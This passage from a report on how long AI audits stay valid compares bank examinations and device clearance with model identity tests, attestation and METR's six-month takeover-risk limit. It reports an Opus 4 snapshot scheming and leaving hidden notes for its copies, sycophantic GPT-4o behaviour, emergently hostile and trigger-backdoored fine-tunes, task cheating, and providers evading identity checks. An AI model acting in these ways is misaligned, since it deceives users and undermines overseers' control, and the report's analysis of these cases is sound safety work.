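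The route sets no maximum age for a predicate, and a predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. Each comparison in such a chain can be reasonable even if the last device differs greatly from the first. If each comparison independently had a 95 per cent chance of preserving some safety property, the property would survive five comparisons only 77 per cent of the time. Even a faithful copy can inherit a flaw that nobody had found when the older device went on sale. A later recall of the predicate does not by itself cancel the clearances that relied on it. AI developers make similar arguments when they describe a release as a minor update of a tested model.

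### How long a bank inspection stays useful

In the United States, supervisors visit banks, examine their books and management, and give each a confidential rating. Until 1997 the scale was called CAMEL, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Examiners rated each of these components and the bank overall from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically weak). Between visits, supervisors could consult either the last inspection, which was old but in which experts had seen confidential information, or the financial reports that every bank files each quarter, which were current but described the bank only indirectly.

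*Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999) describes how federal agencies cut their examination staffs in the early and middle 1980s and examined banks less often, especially those that were small or seemed sound. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later concluded that the cuts had made it harder to detect problems in time to correct them. After many banks failed, Congress passed a law in 1991 that required a full examination every year for most banks and every 18 months for some small, strong ones.

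Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, asked how old a rating could be before it predicted bank failures less well than the quarterly reports did. They built a statistical model from seven figures in the reports, including a bank's capital, overdue loans, net income and holdings of securities, each as a share of its assets. They fitted the model to the banks' accounts at the end of 1985 and to the failures that followed. They then applied it to the accounts from the end of 1987 and compared its predictions with the actual failures between April 1988 and March 1990.

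They had ratings for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed in those two years. They ranked the banks from worst to best, once by CAMEL rating and once by the model's predicted risk, and counted how many of the failures fell within the worst tenth of each ranking. A random tenth would contain about 10 per cent of the failures.

| Date of the data behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by CAMEL ratings | Failures caught by the model |
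|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings, whatever their age | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

The inspections did about as well as the model when no rating was more than two quarters old, but did worse once the sample included older ratings. Each of the first five groups includes all the banks in the groups above it, so the newer ratings partly hide how poorly the older ones did. The last row covers only the old ratings, which missed two in five failures. Over the whole sample, the model caught roughly 34 more of the 244 failures than the ratings did.

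The comparison is complicated because the age of a rating was not random. Examiners tended not to visit banks that seemed sound, so the failures among long-unvisited banks may include many that surprised everyone. But if those failures had been unusually hard to predict, the model should have performed poorly on them too, and it identified 95 per cent of them.

Inspections made the model's data more accurate, so the result does not mean that supervisors could have stopped visiting banks. Examiners check that a bank's reports are accurate and make it recognise losses it has not yet recorded, and the corrected figures then go into the model. Cole and Gunther think this explains why fresh inspections did not beat the model by more. The model was also far better at identifying which banks to inspect than at determining whether a particular bank would fail. Of the 988 banks in its worst tenth,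 nearly four in five survived the two years. Supervisors used this kind of output to bring visits forward and to send their most experienced examiners to troubled banks.

Examiners never designed CAMEL ratings to predict failure, and the economists themselves devised the ranking of banks within a grade by average component score. The period was also one of unusual stress. The economists got similar results for other two-year periods up to 1992, but they could not repeat the test for later years because too few banks failed.

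Hirtle and Lopez studied a different question using a later and larger set of data, about 49,500 full examinations between 1989 and 1995. They asked how long supervisors can learn something about a bank's present condition from an old rating that they can't learn from the latest financial reports. They measured a bank's condition by the rating from its next examination. One model predicted that rating from the financial reports and some background facts, such as the bank's region. A second model added the bank's previous rating. If the second model predicted better, the old inspection still held useful private information.

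Each model gave a probability for every possible rating from 1 to 5. The economists scored the forecasts with the logarithmic scoring rule:

LSR = −(1/N) Σ log pₙ

Here N is the number of banks, and pₙ is the probability the model assigned to the rating that bank n received. A lower score is better. For example, a model might give a bank a 50 per cent chance of a 3, a 30 per cent chance of a 2 and a 20 per cent chance of a 4. With natural logarithms, it scores 0.69 if the bank receives a 3, 1.20 if a 2 and 1.61 if a 4. To put the models in a real supervisor's position, the economists fitted them to one year's examinations and scored them on the next year's.

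Old ratings stayed useful for six quarters (one and a half years) at the start of the period, when the industry was in trouble, and for twelve quarters (three years) during the recovery after 1991. In the forecasts for 1990, adding a rating that was four quarters old raised the probability given to the correct answer by about 17 per cent on average (a geometric average, assuming natural logarithms). A rating seven quarters old raised it by 3 per cent. One that was 13 or more quarters old lowered it by about 19 per cent, so a supervisor would have forecast better without it. Ratings that old significantly worsened the forecasts in all but one of the years tested.

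For troubled banks, those that had scored 3, 4 or 5 at their last examination, the old rating stopped being useful after only three to six quarters, in both good and bad years. Such banks may recover or collapse within months, so their condition is less likely to stay the same than that of sound banks.

Supervisors tend to return sooner to banks they are worried about, which could have distorted the results. The economists checked for this by modelling the timing of visits separately, and the cut-off points hardly changed. They also stress that six to twelve quarters is an upper bound, because by then the old rating has no value left. A sensible supervisor would return earlier, and the economists judged the annual examinations required by the 1991 law to be reasonable.

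The two-quarter and twelve-quarter findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Cole and Gunther compared old ratings with current data as predictors of bank failure, and found that the ratings did worse once they were more than two quarters old. Hirtle and Lopez tested whether an old rating added useful information to current data, and found that it did for up to twelve quarters. For instance, an examiner's year-old judgement of a bank's managers may be a poor predictor of failure on its own but still give a supervisor information that no balance sheet contains.

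The two figures are also based on different outcomes, bank failure and a bank's next rating. Failure is rare and happens mostly at weak banks, whose ratings go out of date fastest. A bank's next rating often resembles its last one, perhaps partly because examiners know the earlier grade and hesitate to depart from it. If so, the longer figure somewhat overstates how informative the old inspection still was.

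More recently, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, built a model that predicts supervisors' ratings of banks from public data with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, then studied where examiners' ratings differed from its predictions. Examiners stayed closer to the predictions when they had less access to private information: when they worked off-site, when their office was more than 50 miles from the bank, or when the bank's shares traded publicly. Even a recent inspection, if done from a distance, may therefore largely repeat what outsiders could have worked out from public data.

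### Which of the shared conditions frontier AI meets

Set side by side, the established practices have a good deal in common, though none of them has every safeguard.

| Practice | What assessors reuse | Main condition | Age limit | Check in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit, earlier years | Tests of controls | No relevant change, and no significant risk | Retest at least every third audit | Questions plus observation or inspection |
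| Financial audit, roll-forward | Work done before the year-end | New work gives a reasonable basis for extending the conclusion | End of the accounting period | Further procedures on the remaining months |
| SOC 2 with a bridge letter | Report on a past period | Company declares no material change | Usually about three months | None by the accountant |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Audit of the management system | System continues to meet the standard | Three years | Surveillance audit at least yearly |
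| 510(k) clearance | Clearance of an older device | Same use, and no different safety questions | None | Comparison at clearance only |
| US bank examination | Last rating | Supervisors see no sign of trouble | One year for most banks | Quarterly financial reports |

The condition that nothing material has changed is the hardest for frontier AI to meet. An auditor can check whether a rule about approving payments is still in force and watch somebody follow it. But an outsider cannot tell from a model's parameters what further training has changed, and the effects can be as uneven as they were in Opus 4.6. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days. At that pace, there would be about ten releases during the three years of an ISO certificate, and one or two during the two quarters in which a CAMEL rating remained about as useful as current data.

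Gomez and colleagues divide internal audits into three levels and judge how quickly the assurance from each would decay. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to decay quickly, as new jailbreaks and ways of prompting appear. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, should decay more slowly, and those about governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, should decay slowest. This ordering is a reasoned judgement that nobody has tested in the way the economists tested bank ratings, but it agrees with the accountants' practice of reusing evidence about a company's controls while checking the figures again each year. A year-old review of how a developer decides on releases might still deserve some weight if somebody has confirmed that the same people and procedures are in place.

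The three-audit rule suits companies that report once a year, but that doesn't justify using the same age limit in AI auditing. In the bank studies, ratings lost their value sooner when the whole industry was changing quickly and when the institution was already weak. Frontier AI is also changing quickly, which supports a shorter limit. The finding about weak institutions suggests that a developer whose last audit found serious problems should be audited again sooner.

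Nobody can yet calculate the right limit for AI as Cole and Gunther did for banks. They point out that a system like theirs typically needs data on 50 to 100 failures, and frontier AI has no comparable record of clearly defined failures. Hirtle and Lopez's approach is more promising because it needs only repeated assessments. If evaluators graded the same developers on the same scale every few months, they could test whether last year's grade still improved a forecast of this year's. Keeping the scale the same is difficult, as METR's revisions of its own tasks have shown.

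Frontier developers partly meet the accountants' rule against reusing older evidence on significant risks, because they commission outside tests of dangerous capabilities for some major releases. But a short test before release may not amount to a current test of the whole risk, as when SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work on Astra. Applied strictly, the rule would stop a rater from citing last year's results to show that a model cannot help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, even if the developer attested that the model was unchanged. Raters could still reuse older evidence on lesser matters. Some current practice does the opposite and reuses older results for the gravest risks, because those tests are expensive and need scarce experts.

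Banking is furthest ahead of frontier AI auditing in its checks between inspections. Every American bank must report a standard set of financial figures each quarter, even when they are unflattering, and examiners periodically verify them. Outsiders have no equivalent for frontier AI. Developers choose much of what goes into their system cards, and public benchmarks can become less informative over time. Such data can still help an auditor decide what to examine next. But without inspectors to verify the data, a statistical model built on it would lack the support that made the bank model accurate.

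These conditions also depend on someone noticing when an assessor ignores them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. Until such a body exists, an AI auditor who relies on an outdated finding mainly risks damage to their reputation.

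## From the tested model to the model in use

Accountants may reuse last year's test of a control only after checking that the control has not changed. This check is harder for an AI model because customers and most auditors see only the model's name and the text it returns. Statisticians and chip makers have built tools to check whether two models are identical, but claims that two models are similar depend much more on the developer's judgement.

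### Comparing two models by their answers

Most outsiders reach a model through an API. The company behind the API may have retrained the model, swapped it for a cheaper one, or quantised it, which means storing its parameters with less precision to save memory. Asking the model what it is doesn't reliably reveal these changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could name their family and developer but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time. Comparing single answers with those of a known copy doesn't work either, because a model's output is partly random. Even with the randomness switched off, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy over 100 prompts.

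Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers using a two-sample test, a standard method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The auditor measures how far apart the two sets of answers are and calculates how often identical models would produce a gap that large by chance.

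Suppose the only prompt is "Name a colour", and the auditor collects ten answers from each side. The trusted copy answers "red" eight times and "blue" twice, while the API answers "red" twice and "blue" eight times. The distance between the two sets is:

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

W₁ is the share of pairs within the trusted copy's answers that match, W₂ is the same share within the API's answers, and B is the share of matches among pairs with one answer from each set. Within each set, 29 of the 45 pairs match, so W₁ and W₂ are both 0.644. Across the sets, 32 of the 100 pairs match, so B is 0.32. The distance is about 0.65.

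To find out whether 0.65 is large, the auditor mixes all twenty answers, deals them at random into two piles of ten, and calculates the distance again. After many repetitions, about 2.3 per cent of the deals give a distance of 0.65 or more. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, the auditor would conclude that the API is serving something different. If the answers had split seven to three in one sample and three to seven in the other, random deals would give a distance at least as large 18 per cent of the time, and the auditor could not tell whether the API is serving something different.

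Real answers are longer, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked models. It nearly always detected when one model replaced an unrelated one, but it detected a swap between two closely related Llama models from Meta only about three times in four.

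A pass is therefore limited evidence that an API serves the original model. If a third of all APIs served an altered model, and an auditor applied a test with 77.4 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, about 11 per cent of the APIs that passed would still be serving an altered model. That is lower than the initial 33 per cent, but the auditor should take the remaining doubt into account when drawing any conclusion from an old result.

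### What tests of commercial services have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their method to 31 endpoints, the addresses at which a company serves a particular model. Nine companies were using these endpoints to sell access to four Llama models. Meta had published the models' weights, so the researchers had a trusted copy for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. In one case, the difference was about as large as that between the Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

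One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the team released its code and a large set of answers, so others can check the method.

A failed test does not prove that a company has cheated or that its version is less safe. An honest provider may fail because it changes how randomly the model picks words, discourages repetition or adds its own standing instructions. The distance also explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test.

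Later researchers have tried to separate honest variation from substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that needs fewer queries and is harder for a dishonest provider to evade. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the observation that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas occasional substitution leaves a few that look out of place. It gives each answer a score:

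z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

"Surprise" measures how improbable the words would be if the claimed model had written them. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the surprise scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This accounts for most of the variation between legitimate configurations. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than legitimate configurations would normally produce.

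At 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. They also built mixtures in which a different model wrote 10 per cent of the answers. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. After the researchers calibrated the rank-based test and Gao's test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither caught any of the mixtures in the comparison.

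A model's immediate predecessor can be among the hardest substitutes to detect, which bears directly on old audits. *API-TAIL* had its weakest result when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected a 10 per cent substitution, even with 400 requests. Through another provider, it detected the same older release 69 per cent of the time with 200 requests.

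Other researchers have watched endpoints for change instead of comparing them with a trusted copy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to several possible next tokens, and the researchers looked for lasting shifts in those numbers. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints. The six providers with the most frequent changes had between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year.

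If changes occur at random, an endpoint that changes once a year on average has about a 61 per cent chance of staying the same for six months. At 2.2 changes a year, the chance is 33 per cent. Some of these changes may have been new chips or serving software with no effect on safety. Even so, an auditor who assumes that an endpoint has stayed the same for half a year has a considerable chance of being wrong.

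Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need them. It searches for prompts at which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next tokens. A tiny change in the weights can then make one token much more likely, so that answers that had been mixed become nearly all the same. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

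A rater may also unknowingly cite an assessment of the wrong model if the researchers accessed the model through a reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's in some cases and nearly twice as high in others.

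| Study | Endpoints | Period | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, serving Llama models | Summer 2024 | 11 differed from the published weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 189 | Over four months | 29 showed suspected changes |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 53, mostly cheap | 23 days | 8 showed lasting changes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, from three resellers | One measurement period | 11 failed a fingerprint check |

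Most of these figures come from third parties serving open-weight models, and nobody chose the endpoints to represent the market, so the figures do not estimate how often the leading developers alter their own products. But the leading developers' products can also change unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's serving systems in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

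For a closed frontier model, outsiders also lack the trusted copy that Gao and colleagues had. An assessor with access before release could instead save many answers from the tested checkpoint, repeat the prompts after launch, and compare the results. This would be one way to do the identity check that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2. Filters and standing instructions in the product would complicate the comparison, so the assessor would need the same kind of access both times.

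A determined provider could still defeat the check. Cai and colleagues describe a company that recognises known test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. They also found that mixing answers from the genuine model and its substitute helps to conceal the substitution. When a quantised version wrote 20 per cent of the answers, Gao's test performed no better than chance.

### What hardware attestation proves

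Special hardware can provide stronger evidence of identity. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer where even the machine's owner cannot read or alter the work in progress. The chip can also sign a statement about the software running inside, using a key that nobody can extract. Checking this statement from another computer is called remote attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses enclaves to tie an audit to later use of the model. The developer sends the encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the result and hashes of the model and the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code.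 When somebody later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the audit record. It then signs each reply so the user can confirm which model produced it and what score that model received.

In the invented Heron case, the May release would have had a different hash from the March checkpoint, so the rating organisation could not have attached the March result to the May product under this scheme.

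The proof covers only the exact files used in the test. A valid record shows what score a particular model received on a particular test, but not whether the test measured the danger people care about. Tools and filters outside the enclave can change without affecting the model's hash. The developer may also run other copies of the model elsewhere without attestation.

Even this prototype used a proxy assessment. Its enclaves could not hold the full model comfortably, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They designed an extra step in which the enclave certifies that the compressed model came from the full one, so that others can accept the audit as an approximation. The certificate does not show that the two models behave in the same way. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave, compared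 with 58.9 per cent for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. Their rates of toxic output were closer, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent respectively. The approximation was therefore better for toxicity than for general knowledge, which nobody could have predicted from the certificate.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of attestation evidence depends on the enclave's design, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the chip maker's own systems. Attestation shifts the user's trust from the AI company to the hardware company, which has less reason to misstate which model is running but may still have flaws in its chips.

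Speed and cost need not be serious obstacles. The prototype, which ran on ordinary processors, produced about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. But when Cai and colleagues ran a small model on a graphics processor with a built-in enclave, they lost less than 3 per cent of its total output under heavy use. Size is the greater difficulty, because the largest models need many processors at once. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), enclaves on graphics processors did not yet support work spread over several processors, although the chip maker Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation.

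Customers cannot currently ask for this proof either. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none offered attested use of its models through its API. Customers of these companies still have to rely largely on the company's word that it is serving the model it tested.

### Testing an early checkpoint

A way to prove that the tested and released models are identical would not help with most pre-release tests, because developers often acknowledge that the two differ. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, the company gave outside teams early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions with fewer safeguards.

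OpenAI gave more detail about o3 in its response to a Future of Life Institute survey. Outside assessors received early checkpoints "as well as the final launch candidate models", and the longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks. The UK institute also tested an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI did not specify in its answer which findings came from which version. This matters because readers need much less evidence to apply a launch candidate's results to the product than to apply results from a checkpoint several weeks older.

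In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days for some testers. In the same report, former staff objected that the company tested earlier checkpoints rather than the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released versions.

Developers have good reasons to test early. An outside team that waits for the last checkpoint may have only a few days before launch, and may find a problem too late for the developer to fix it. A developer might also hesitate to make small corrections late in the process if each one restarted the full set of tests. A sensible compromise would be to run slow, expert-led tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the quicker ones on the final version. This resembles an accountant's roll-forward, provided the repeated tests concern the same risks.

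OpenAI could also measure whether two checkpoints are "basically identical". It has both sets of weights, and could publish how much their answers differ, along with the scores of both on the same dangerous-capability tests. The size of the difference on the relevant tests would be informative, and an outside assessor could check it at little cost. A strict test of equality would be unhelpful, since the most sensitive methods detect even one step of training.

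Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had a bad early result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading software and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic published the finding in its system card. It said that the snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, but that later training had largely fixed the fault and its own tests of later versions supported this. Apollo had used extreme scenarios, and thought that the model's efforts would probably have failed in practice.

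Anthropic's reply is plausible, and it would have been wrong to describe the released model as if it were the snapshot. But the reply depends on a few weeks of training being able to greatly change how a model behaves. A developer must apply the same reasoning to good early results, so a favourable finding from a snapshot of the same age would have needed just as much fresh evidence before anyone applied it to the released Opus 4.

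### Borrowing results from a related model

Some developers also reuse results from a model they have already released. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its policy required a full safety evaluation only if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one evaluated, meaning a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements from further training and better elicitation. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but it voluntarily ran a smaller set of tests and kept the stricter protections it had adopted for Opus 4.

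Evidence that a new model is similar to its predecessor might be enough to justify keeping strict protections but not removing or omitting them. A developer that keeps them because the predecessor might have been dangerous wastes some effort if the new model turns out to be weaker. Removing or omitting them because the predecessor seemed safe exposes other people to the consequences of a mistake.

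A related model can also serve as a deliberate worst case. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because outsiders could do the same once they had the weights. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of its risk framework. This kind of argument works even if the two models differ, as long as the tested version is at least as dangerous as anything a user could make from the released one. Better training methods could later make that assumption false, and OpenAI cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

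OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method and results of this work rather than repeat it, saying that few organisations outside the large AI companies had the equipment and skill for such training. It changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers' comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Such a review can expose a weak experiment, but it cannot show whether an independent team using different methods would have produced a more dangerous model.

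### The EU route for "similarly safe or safer" models

European rules give the argument from similarity a formal role. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter. They assumed that the extra duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

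Under the code, a signatory company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, been found acceptable and been reported to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and is presumed to if the model is its own. Finally, the company must have no other reasonable grounds for thinking the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

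The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The two models must also have no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably increase the risk. The company has to allow a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

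If a model qualifies, the company need not have independent evaluators test it for that risk, an exemption that the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes. The company may also not have to publish a summary of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or put the newer model through the full process.

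The code's shortcut is stricter than the American 510(k) route for medical devices because it should prevent long chains of comparison. A model that took the shortcut has not completed the full assessment, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for another model. Losing a reference also affects the models that relied on it. The weakest point is the exception for models already on the market in July 2025, because some of them may never have had the kind of assessment the code now requires.

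The benchmark condition is also harder to apply than it sounds, because short benchmarks can miss real differences between models. If each model answers a different set of 200 questions and gets about half of them right, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their scores is roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points. A new model that was truly 5 points better could easily appear equal. Using the same questions for both models reduces this uncertainty. So does using more questions, but "lightweight" benchmarks are attractive because they are short. A company should therefore have to show that any difference is small, which is a stronger requirement than failing to find one.

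In the developers' favour, requiring every test to be repeated would use scarce expert time on models that add no new danger. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model is an obvious candidate for the exemption. The code still requires the company to compare the two models. The main loss is a second opinion on whether that comparison was right, at the point where the company has most to gain from concluding that it was.

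### When a small change alters behaviour

An argument from similarity fails if a seemingly minor change has large effects on something nobody compared. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

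OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes that had each seemed helpful on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had probably weakened the influence that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch specifically measured flattery, and the company released the update because the test and trial results were good.

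In this case, OpenAI had tested the version it released, but its comparison with the previous version left out the property that changed. The case therefore shows a gap in what was measured rather than an outdated test, which is a narrower point than critics of reused results often use it to make. A claim that the two versions were similar, based on the same measurements, would also have passed. OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. Under that rule, the testers' unease might have been enough to delay the update.

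Experiments on fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, suggest why such effects are difficult to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

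The researchers also trained a version on similar flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for the flaws to use in a security lesson. That version did not become hostile in the same way. A reviewer who knew only that the developer had "added insecure code examples" could not have predicted the outcome, because it depended on the apparent purpose of the examples. A list of changes therefore helps a reviewer decide what to retest but is a poor substitute for retesting.

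Gao and colleagues had found a milder version of the same spillover. They trained a small Llama model briefly on programming examples and compared its continuations of Wikipedia text with the original model's. Their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. An auditor can therefore use checks on a model's answers to detect that training in one area has affected another, but not to determine whether the effect is harmful.

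Neither case shows how often routine updates go wrong. Betley and colleagues chose training data that a careful developer would try to exclude, and the effect was weaker in some other models. Many updates have presumably caused no comparable trouble. The two failures justify repeating tests on the final version, including tests of properties nobody intended to change, but a developer can fairly argue that they do not justify a months-long audit after every revision.

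Repeated tests can also miss problems. In another of Betley's experiments, the model became hostile only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and otherwise seemed normal. An auditor who did not know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong, whether they compared the model with its predecessor or ran new tests on it.

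## Assessments that state how long they hold

Most assessments describe the system that the auditors examined but do not say how long the description will stay true. An auditor can instead name a period and the conditions that must hold during it. METR, the evaluator behind the time horizon measure, did this in November 2025, when OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR drew a conclusion about both that model and anything OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

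METR had tried a different kind of limit in its evaluation of GPT-5 earlier that year. It found that further "incremental" development was unlikely to be dangerous, and defined incremental as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no riskier design or permissions. The size of the permitted improvement depended on the test, since GPT-5's horizon was about 1.5 times o3's on METR's old tasks and 1.8 times on the enlarged set. The limit was also circular, because a new model had to be measured before anyone could tell whether the finding covered it. METR acknowledged this circularity and switched to a limit in months.

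### From one measurement to a six-month limit

The conclusion concerned two developments that METR regards as precursors to an AI takeover. In one, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise cause a rapid rise in capabilities. In the other, called rogue replication, a system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently, and evades shutdown. METR left out most forms of sabotage inside OpenAI. It also did not assess whether people could misuse the model, for instance to make biological weapons, so the report is not evidence on misuse.

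METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes. METR then looked for reasons the new estimate might be too low. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting those as successes raised the estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper end of 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex harness, but the model did much worse with it, with a horizon of less than an hour.

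METR then estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. It used a bootstrap, which gauges uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. Each redraw includes some tasks and attempts more than once and omits others, so it produces slightly different estimates of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models.

METR also allowed for models that OpenAI might be using internally before their release. It treated the tested level of capability as 60 days old, so its projection included two extra months of growth. If horizons double every four months, 60 days adds about 41 per cent. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything about the real gap between internal use and release.

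For each future date, METR then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one redraw in forty exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. A rough calculation helps explain this figure. Five months plus the head start makes seven months of growth. In that time, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would reach about 9 hours if it doubled every four months. A true starting horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval, would reach 11 hours 40 minutes if it doubled every seven months, and 19 hours 37 minutes if it doubled every four. METR's figure lies between the last two, presumably because few redraws combined a very high start with very fast growth.

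OpenAI's chance of going higher may have been more than the 2.5 per cent the percentile suggests, because every redraw assumed that growth would continue at a rate consistent with the past. METR excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and exceptionally large increases in computing power from its conclusion, and noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its final limit.

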